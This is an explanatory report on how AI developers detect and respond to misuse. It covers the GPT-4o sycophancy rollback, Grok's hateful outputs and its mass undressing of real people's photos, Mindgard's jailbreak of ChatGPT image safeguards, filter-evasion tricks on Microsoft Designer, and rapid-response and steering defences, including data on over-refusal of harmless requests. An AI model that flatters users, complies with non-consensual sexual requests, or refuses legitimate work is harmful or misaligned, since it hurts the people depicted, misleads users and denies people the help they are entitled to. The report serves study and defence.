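Automated systems can block a message instantly, but decisions about a person usually need more context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Classifiers, reasoning models, fingerprints and lists of blocked terms flag an account or conversation. A trained reviewer then examines the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour.

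The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for deeper investigation. Investigators use structured criteria to assess risk, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to detect new accounts. Users can appeal.

OpenAI's child safety team reports every instance of child sexual abuse material it identifies to NCMEC, including requests for such material, and immediately bans the account. In November 2026, the company introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find this material. The warnings explain the consequences and point to specialist help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

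Enforcement is more complicated when the user is a customer of another company that builds on OpenAI's models. OpenAI asks these companies to attach a scrambled identifier to each request, so it can trace abuse to one person without learning their name. It notifies the company about users who try to make or upload abuse material, and can cut off the company's app if it keeps failing to act.

### Privacy, cost and downloaded models

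This monitoring means that a company examines what people write, sometimes when they are distressed. Clifford notes that developers can study broad patterns of misuse without staff reading individual conversations. That works for spotting a new kind of scam, but deciding fairly whether to ban someone may require a person to read what the user wrote. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems, which reduces the intrusion but doesn't eliminate it.

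The computing power needed varies widely with the method. Anthropic's probe adds very little, while OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Smaller companies also have to pay for reviewers and a way to report crimes. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides review queues and a connection to NCMEC, but companies still have to find the reviewers.

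Clifford observes that someone who runs a downloaded model can often disable its filters by changing a few lines of code. An honest operator can add the filter gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also free to download, but nothing in the model's weights requires it.

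## How a developer responds to a misuse incident

Developers often learn from outsiders what their safeguards have missed. Users post screenshots, researchers send reports and journalists ask for comment. Regulators and courts have also intervened over fake nudes made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and over deaths linked to chatbots.

The right response depends on where the fault came from. If a user finds a weakness that has been in the model all along, the developer has no safe earlier version to return to, so it has to block the technique and may ban the user. If the developer caused the problem with a bad update or instruction, it can undo the change. In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok's system prompt, which xAI lets them read, contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune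 (2025) reported that, according to an xAI engineer, the company reverted the instruction as soon as people pointed it out.

### From the first report to new rules

A developer usually starts by reproducing the problem. It then applies a hot fix, updates its filters, retrains the model and rewrites its rules.

| Step | What it takes | Rough time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the problem | The prompt, the model version and often many attempts | Hours to days | Everything, until a fix follows |
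| Hot fix | Access to the system prompt, a list of blocked terms or an off switch | Hours | The model can still produce the output |
| Update the filters | Examples of the attack and of similar harmless requests | A day to two weeks | New variants of the attack |
| Retrain the model | New training data, computing power and a round of tests | Weeks to months | Attacks unlike those in the training data |
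| Rewrite the rules | Agreement on what the model should do and what should stop a launch | Days to months | Whether the model follows the rules |

The times are rough estimates, based on the few timelines that companies have published. Developers also skip steps or change their order.

The quickest fixes tend to be the narrowest because they don't change the model's weights. Blocking a term stops only requests that contain it. A new line in the system prompt covers more requests, but it works only in products that use that prompt, and the model may not always follow it. To cover a whole class of requests, the developer has to work out what they have in common, collect examples and check that harmless requests still get through.

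A developer that needs to act quickly can also switch off an entire feature, as Google did with Gemini's images of people. This stops harmless uses too. Withdrawing a bad update is quick and thorough, but it only helps if the previous version was better.

### Shorter conversations in Bing, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in early February 2023. The chatbot sometimes went off topic or gave rude answers in long conversations. On 17 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply.

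Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. After five turns, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text from the model's context. The company said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft could impose the limit easily because it did not need to know which conversations would go wrong. The limit cut off all long conversations, including good ones, and users objected. The following week, Microsoft raised the limits slightly and said it intended to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By the end of March, users had 20 turns per conversation and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

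### A flattering update to GPT-4o, April 2025

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave an unusually full account of its own mistake. An update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

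OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The cause lay in post-training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

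None of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, while some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users and later called this the wrong decision.

On 2 May, OpenAI announced that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers.

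The rollback removed the fault within days, but it also removed any improvements the update had made. Retraining is slower than a rollback. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, so a problem could last much longer if there were no good earlier version to restore.

### Grok's instructions, July 2025

Grok also answers posts publicly on X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code behind these replies. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the replies, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account posted that xAI was removing the posts and had begun blocking hate speech before publication,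 PolitiFact reported.

Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the blame on users. xAI's own investigation found the company at fault. Staff tested different versions of Grok's instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. As a result, Grok matched the tone of hateful threads instead of declining to join in. It also made some Nazi references without any such prompting.

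xAI said the code had brought back outdated instructions by mistake. It removed them, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt. But the tone was perhaps not entirely an accident, because by 6 July the company had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. Reporters at the *New York Times* tested the effect of such changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok with its successive system prompts. Asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, the May version avoided the question, while the July version made a definite claim, according to The Decoder. A few lines of instructions can therefore change a model's behaviour without retraining, which is why a bad prompt does damage so fast and why a new one is such a convenient fix.

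The repair did not last long. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July with an instruction that still allowed politically incorrect statements if the model could support them well. Users then found that the new model searched for Musk's views before answering controversial questions. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. On 13 July the prompt contained a note that a fix to the underlying model was in progress, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). On 15 July xAI said it had changed the prompt again (quoted in Willison, 2025).

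xAI had also had to reverse a change to Grok's prompt in May, after the chatbot made claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised modification, as it had in February, according to The Decoder. Reverting a bad instruction corrects the output but does nothing about how the instruction got into the product. By July this had gone wrong three times in six months.

### ChatGPT's violent images, June 2026

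Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found in 2026 that ChatGPT would produce gory and sexualised images in response to a prompt that looked harmless. The images included a dead young woman covered in blood and another woman tied up and gagged. The BBC saw some of them, and MyJoyOnline carried its report.

Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the block. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it in June, and said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers made more small changes and still got disturbing images. They said they could also still exploit an earlier weakness involving nude deepfakes, which OpenAI believed it had fixed.

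OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, with both automated and human review, but didn't explain why the model had produced the images. An input filter can easily miss a request that looks innocent. Checking the finished image should be more reliable, since blood and nudity look much the same however the prompt is worded. The results suggest that this check also missed some images, or that its threshold was too lenient.

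In July, Mindgard found that the technique also worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it, although Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. A developer that tries a reported prompt only a few times may therefore wrongly conclude that nothing needs fixing. Grok's developer, by then called SpaceXAI, did not respond to Axios. OpenAI's patch did not protect Grok's users, even after the weakness had become public.

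### From one example to a whole class

To stop small variations on an attack, a developer has to infer the whole class of attacks from the few it has seen. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested in *Rapid Response* whether one example of each type could be enough. They used six types of jailbreak, including encoded requests and conversations that gradually lead up to a forbidden subject.

For each type of attack, a language model summarised how the example worked, then made 1,000 attempts to write variants aimed at other kinds of harm. The researchers fine-tuned an input classifier on these variants and on harmless requests. They tested it on new attacks of the same types and on altered versions, such as a request in a different code.

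The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the familiar types of attack and more than 15 for the altered ones. If half the attacks in each group had succeeded before, about 0.2% of the familiar ones and 3% of the altered ones would still succeed. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. The average attack success rate across both tests was about 1.3% when the researchers trained the classifier with the variants, compared with 12% when they used repeated copies of the original examples. The researchers also had a language model write text patterns to block, a more elaborate version of a list of banned terms. These patterns worked well against familiar attacks but much less well against altered ones, which fits what happened to OpenAI's patches.

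Peng and colleagues assume somebody notices the first successful attack. But a careful criminal won't report one, and Mindgard seems to have waited weeks for a proper response to its report. The method is also a poor defence when a single answer could do great harm, because the developer responds only after the model has given it. It suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where the attacker needs many exchanges to get anything useful.

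### Keeping the filter up to date

Attacks keep changing after a patch. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled data and found that its performance declined over the next nine months. The paper proposes regularly retraining the detector on new prompts that the detector has labelled itself. This works only while attacks change slowly enough for most of those labels to be right.

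*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates its filter when it detects prompts that differ from its training data. It reached its best result against each new attack in 2 to 38 update steps, with a median of 2. But harmful requests don't always look unusual. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on misinformation about territorial disputes, and its F1 score was only 18.8% because the text looked ordinary and didn't trigger an update.

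Ming and colleagues describe a system in daily use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a filter for chatbots. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then spend five hours writing about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples and three hours checking them. The system keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, along with some of the easier ones. It spends another six hours training a new filter on these and on examples kept from earlier threats, so that the new filter still catches those earlier threats.

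The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the new filter needs a second stage of training. The same work used to take Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and passed it to the staff.

The updates also reduced false alarms. On a new kind of role-play jailbreak, the original filter caught 97.4% of harmful requests but wrongly blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 97.7% and wrongly blocked 1.7%. But the system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. The 16 hours begin when staff confirm a threat, which may be long after the first attack.

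Sangfor keeps people in charge of that first step because an attacker who could feed false examples into the system might make it learn the wrong thing. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) also never changes the live rules automatically; a failure only starts an investigation. It usually changes the filter's written categories instead of retraining the filter. It also keeps all variants from one attack campaign in the same group of examples, so that a proposed change has to work on attacks it wasn't designed for.

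*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system without this human check. The system searches for new public collections of jailbreaks at a chosen interval, such as weekly or monthly, and adds them to its store of known attacks. It picks collections partly by popularity, which an attacker could probably inflate.

### Patches that refuse too much

A developer can also patch the model's behaviour without waiting for the next full release. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes adding a short learned prefix to every prompt. The developer trains the prefix on answers from a safer model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The prefix is meant as a stopgap between full releases, which are infrequent and costly.

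A patch that stops the reported prompt can still miss similar harmful requests or block harmless ones. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which open-weight models had given harmful answers. For each case, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless requests with similar wording or structure. They then tested four methods that push a model's internal signals towards refusal while it runs. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, including the original ones, and the percentage of harmless requests answered.

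| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | Gemma-3-4B: harmful refused | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 31.2% | 97.1% | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 58.5% | 76.8% |

AST pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt, and it refused more harmless requests than any other method. The other methods are designed to intervene more selectively. On Gemma, AdaSteer refused as many harmful requests as AST and answered three times as many harmless ones, but on Llama it too refused about a third of the harmless requests.

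A safeguard can make a model refuse more harmless requests with almost no change in its score on general tests such as MMLU. CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell by 26 points. These requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals. The change would most affect people who regularly ask about the same subject for good reasons, such as security researchers after a patch that blocks hacking advice.

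## Sexual images of real people, from 2024 to Grok

A filter that checks finished pictures can detect nudity, but not whether the person shown is real or has consented. A developer that wants to stop fake nudes therefore needs other clues, such as a celebrity's name in the prompt or a photograph uploaded by the user. The developer can also block all sexual pictures, which is simpler but excludes much art and fiction.

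### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer, January 2024

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post reportedly had more than 47 million views before it disappeared. Graphika, a disinformation research firm, traced the pictures to a community on 4chan. Members of a Telegram group had also been sharing ways to bypass the safeguards of Microsoft's image tools.

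The news site 404 Media reported that Microsoft Designer refused prompts that named Taylor Swift but accepted "Taylor 'singer' Swift", and that users got sexual pictures by describing a scene without sexual words. Microsoft changed Designer within days, and 404 Media reported that these tricks had stopped working. A better prompt filter would be enough to block both, so Microsoft may not have changed the model itself.

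X blocked searches for Swift's name on 27 January to limit the spread of the pictures, but users had already reposted them on X and other platforms. X restored the searches two days later.

A list of blocked names protects celebrities better than it protects private people, because it can't include everyone. It also doesn't help when a user uploads a photograph and refers to the person only as "her".

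### Consent in Sora 2, autumn 2025

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a social app in which people could record themselves and choose who could use their likeness. The app was meant to refuse to make videos of living people who had not consented.

This rule did not cover the dead. After users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI stopped generating his likeness on 16 October at his estate's request. It also began letting representatives of recently deceased public figures opt out. Sora had also reproduced the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and face without his permission, which the rule already prohibited. On 20 October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

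An opt-in rule suits sexual images well, although these disputes were not mainly about sexual videos. Under such a rule, the developer doesn't have to guess whether somebody would object, but it still has to recognise that the person in a picture is real.

### How the Grok trend began

xAI gave Grok's users much more freedom. Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, reports that a lawsuit by Virginia quotes xAI's early promise that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

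In May 2025, 404 Media reported that users could reply to a woman's photograph on X and ask Grok to remove her clothes, and Grok would publicly reply with an image of her in a bikini or lingerie. In August, The Verge reported that Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, had made explicit videos of Taylor Swift from an otherwise innocuous prompt. xAI still rolled out its image generator on X in December, and by the end of the month many users were asking Grok to undress people.

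Most of these requests targeted women and girls. A typical request was "Put her in a bikini", but some users asked for sexual poses, or for blood and bruises. Removing images of children from the training data would probably have helped little, because users provided the photographs of children.

xAI seems to have had few people working on the problem. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put its monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

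### What the counts measured

Those who tried to measure the trend included the news agency Reuters, the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, a researcher whose count Bloomberg published, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse.

| Who counted | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Requests to Grok during ten minutes on 2 January 2026 | 102 attempts to put women in bikinis |
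| AI Forensics | 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January | 2% appeared to show people aged 18 or younger |
| Researcher in Bloomberg | Grok's images over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million Grok images, 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children |

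The hourly figure was 84 times the combined output of the five leading deepfake websites. American officials soon used it, for example in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). But it comes from a single day, so it is weak evidence of the total.

The Center's estimate equals about 11,400 images an hour over 11 days, or 1.7 times as many. Day-to-day changes in use may explain some of the difference, but the Center also used a broad definition that included people in swimwear or underwear. It did not examine the prompts, so its total includes pictures made from text alone, which may not show real people. The number of photographs that users altered without consent could therefore be well below three million.

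The estimate for children is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images* (Willis, 2026) reports that nearly 30% of these pictures were still visible on X a week or more after researchers identified them. Some pictures that X had marked as removed were still available at separate web addresses.

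These counts cover only X. Wired reported on 7 January that Grok's own website and app were producing far more graphic material. AI Forensics examined 800 items from the website and app and judged that almost 10% were photorealistic depictions of very young people in sexual activity. The sample included only what researchers could recover, so the share may differ across all of Grok's output.

### Paywalls, a filter and three national blocks

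Over the next ten weeks, xAI restricted Grok several times, and three governments temporarily blocked it.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What moved | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok's account on X makes pictures only for paying users | Access | X's "Edit image" feature and Grok's website and app |
| 10 to 16 January | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines block Grok | Access, by government order | Use in other countries |
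| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | Rule and filter | Other ways of using Grok, both on X and elsewhere |
| By 19 March | Grok Imagine requires a subscription on Grok's website and app | Access | Use by subscribers |

A paywall limits who can make a picture but doesn't change how the model behaves. It probably reduces the number of abusive requests, and paying users are easier to identify, but the company is then charging for the feature people are complaining about. On 23 January, 35 American attorneys general wrote to xAI to demand safeguards that did more than put such images behind a paywall, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*.

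The attorneys general made other demands too, according to the Washington State Attorney General. These included deleting existing images, acting against the users who made them, and letting people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. The last demand resembles Sora's consent rule, except that people would have to opt out instead of opting in.

The restriction of 14 January went further than the first paywall, because X said it applied to paying users as well. But Politico found that it did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). This suggests that xAI had filtered particular features rather than retrained the model to refuse, since retraining would probably have affected every product that used the model.

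The national blocks were short. The Philippines restored access after five days, when xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia did so after 12 days, when X announced additional safety measures, and Indonesia did so after 22 days.

### What testers found afterwards

On 26 January, CBS News reported that verified X users and users of Grok's separate app and website could still use Grok to undress people in images without their consent. Malaysia and the Philippines had already lifted their blocks on Grok, though the CBS report does not establish whether users there could still do this.

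Reuters ran a larger test, in which reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues. Grok produced sexualised pictures in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) later that month. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. Grok produced such pictures even when users warned that the people shown had not consented, as InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026) also notes.

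Reuters also gave the same or very similar prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. Grok's competitors therefore already had safeguards against such requests, but these did not always work. In December 2025, Wired had reported that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. In June 2026, Mindgard said it could still exploit a weakness in ChatGPT involving nude deepfakes.

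The scandal also put pressure on other companies. On 13 January, eight US senators asked X and other AI companies for information about "bikini" and "non-nude" images made without consent, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). But the clearest changes by xAI's rivals came before the scandal, when Microsoft fixed Designer and OpenAI tightened its rules for Sora.

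Wired found in June 2026 that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) also covered the finding. xAI had therefore not deleted all the existing images, which the attorneys general had asked it to do in January. The images could date from before the January restrictions, so their presence alone doesn't prove that the filter was still failing.

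### xAI's own account

The company has mostly blamed the people who misuse Grok. In early January, X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January, Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. He added that Grok made pictures only when users asked and refused anything illegal, but that hostile prompts could sometimes produce something unexpected.

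Musk's denial concerns only naked children, while many of the pictures in the counts showed people in bikinis or underwear. The denial is harder to reconcile with the material from Grok's website that AI Forensics had described a week earlier.

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and was using the name SpaceXSI by November. In a statement that month, the company called child sexual abuse material "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent also had no place in Grok. It promised to help the authorities pursue offenders, Barmann reports. None of this explains why Grok complied with so many of the requests.

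Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges in the state's lawsuit that the company removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that weak protection was "not a failure but a feature". The British MP Jess Asato makes a similar argument in her own case against xAI. Grok users had made sexualised fakes of her, including a video in which someone drugs her with chloroform.

According to InternetUA, Asato's lawyers found that Grok's instructions forbid helping with crimes but place no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. xAI could reply that this permission never applied to Asato because she is a real MP, but that depends on Grok recognising that an uploaded photograph shows a real person. When Grok fails to recognise this, the permission allows even the most violent requests.

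### Investigations and lawsuits by late 2026

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, X announced its new restriction two days later, and Ofcom called it a "welcome development" but continued to investigate. The investigation was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material, in an update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

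During its investigation, Ofcom found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X, and X fixed this immediately. The fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom concludes that X broke the law on illegal content, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block the site.

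Ofcom's powers over a chatbot depend on the service through which people use it. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that many chatbots fall partly or entirely outside Britain's Online Safety Act. The Act covers services where users interact with one another, search services and services that produce pornographic material.

The European Commission also opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act in January and had not reached a decision by 3 December. The law requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports, even though the chatbot was built into the platform. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The duty to assess risks does little to make a platform test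 its own image generator if the platform can leave it out of the assessment.

French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February, and prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he did not appear. Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by early March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. In June, before Ofcom or the Commission reached a conclusion, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated the country's privacy law.

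Most of the action in the United States has been in the courts. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March, alleging that a user had turned pictures of them into abuse images. Michigan Public (2026) reports that plaintiffs from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined the case in July. The amended complaint also names Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and alleges that xAI did not give the authorities enough information about a suspected offender.

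Adult women have brought a separate proposed class action over sexual deepfakes. In July, a federal judge in California let them keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September, xAI failed to have the case paused or moved to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable.

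A survivor of child sexual abuse filed another suit in August. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) says she accuses xAI of using decades-old pictures of her abuse to generate new material through Grok. Fingerprint matching could catch the old pictures on upload, but not the new versions.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, arguing that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Both states want the court to order stronger safeguards and payment. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. If courts accept the argument, deleting an image after a complaint may not be enough to avoid liability, because the fault would lie in the product's design. That would give developers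 a reason to build in safeguards before launch.

### New laws on deepfakes and undressing tools

American federal law mainly deals with images after someone has made them. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Minnesota has banned the undressing apps themselves, according to *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) by Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm in the Tennessee case.

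Britain had already passed a law against creating intimate images of people without their consent. On 12 January 2026, the government said it would bring the offence into force that week, and it also planned to ban undressing tools. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

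In the spring, Canadian MPs amended a criminal law bill to cover AI-generated intimate images, including "nearly nude" ones. They voted down a proposal to add other sexualised or humiliating images of the kind Grok users had requested in January, such as those showing a person in a transparent bathing suit or covered in blood or bruises.

Until the European Union banned the systems, its laws dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026). The Digital Services Act could be applied to Grok because it was part of X, but not to separate undressing apps, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*. The EU therefore added a ban to its AI Act, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their yearly worldwide turnover.

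The ban covers both tools built to undress people in images and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). A general image generator with weak filters could therefore be banned even if its developer never intended this use.

The definition of a forbidden image is narrower. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a realistic depiction of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. An ordinary bikini picture of an adult may fall outside that wording, although "put her in a bikini" was the typical request in the Grok scandal. Canada's "nearly nude" amendment seems better suited to such pictures.

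Nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, 2026). The ten sites received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools.

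A check on the ban's first day can't show how well the EU will enforce it. But the only site that had apparently gone offline was governed by Estonian law, so the EU may find it harder to stop operators based elsewhere.

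## Self-harm, teenagers and planned violence in chatbots

Conversations about suicide or a planned attack are harder to filter than fake nudes, because they may run for months and any single message can pass for ordinary sadness, anger or curiosity. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched ChatGPT for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI and its competitors have since changed their rules several times, mostly after lawsuits, press reports and a school shooting.

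### Lawsuits over suicides, and Meta's guidelines

Character.AI is a service where users chat with invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that one of the characters had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. In January 2026, the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle the Garcia case and several others, so no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

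The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has denied the allegations, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This acknowledgment makes one part of the complaint more plausible, but it doesn't establish what caused Adam's death.

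In the same month, Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them. A chatbot could have flirted with a child without being jailbroken and while following Meta's written rules, so better training on those rules would not have helped.

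More families sued OpenAI in the following months. By February 2026, a court had coordinated several mental-health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company asked people to reserve judgment, saying that the first filings often leave out facts that emerge later. In June, several American states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of possible harm to users, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

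### Finding out who is a teenager

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. After a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, switch off voice mode or restrict image generation. Parents can't read the conversations. If OpenAI's systems and human reviewers find signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent, but shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. These protections work only if the family links the accounts and the teenager doesn't use a different one.

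In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which does not require parents' involvement. The system uses signals such as a user's behaviour to estimate whether they are under 18. If they appear to be, ChatGPT applies stricter limits on content involving graphic violence, self-harm, dangerous challenges, unhealthy body ideals and romantic or sexual role play.

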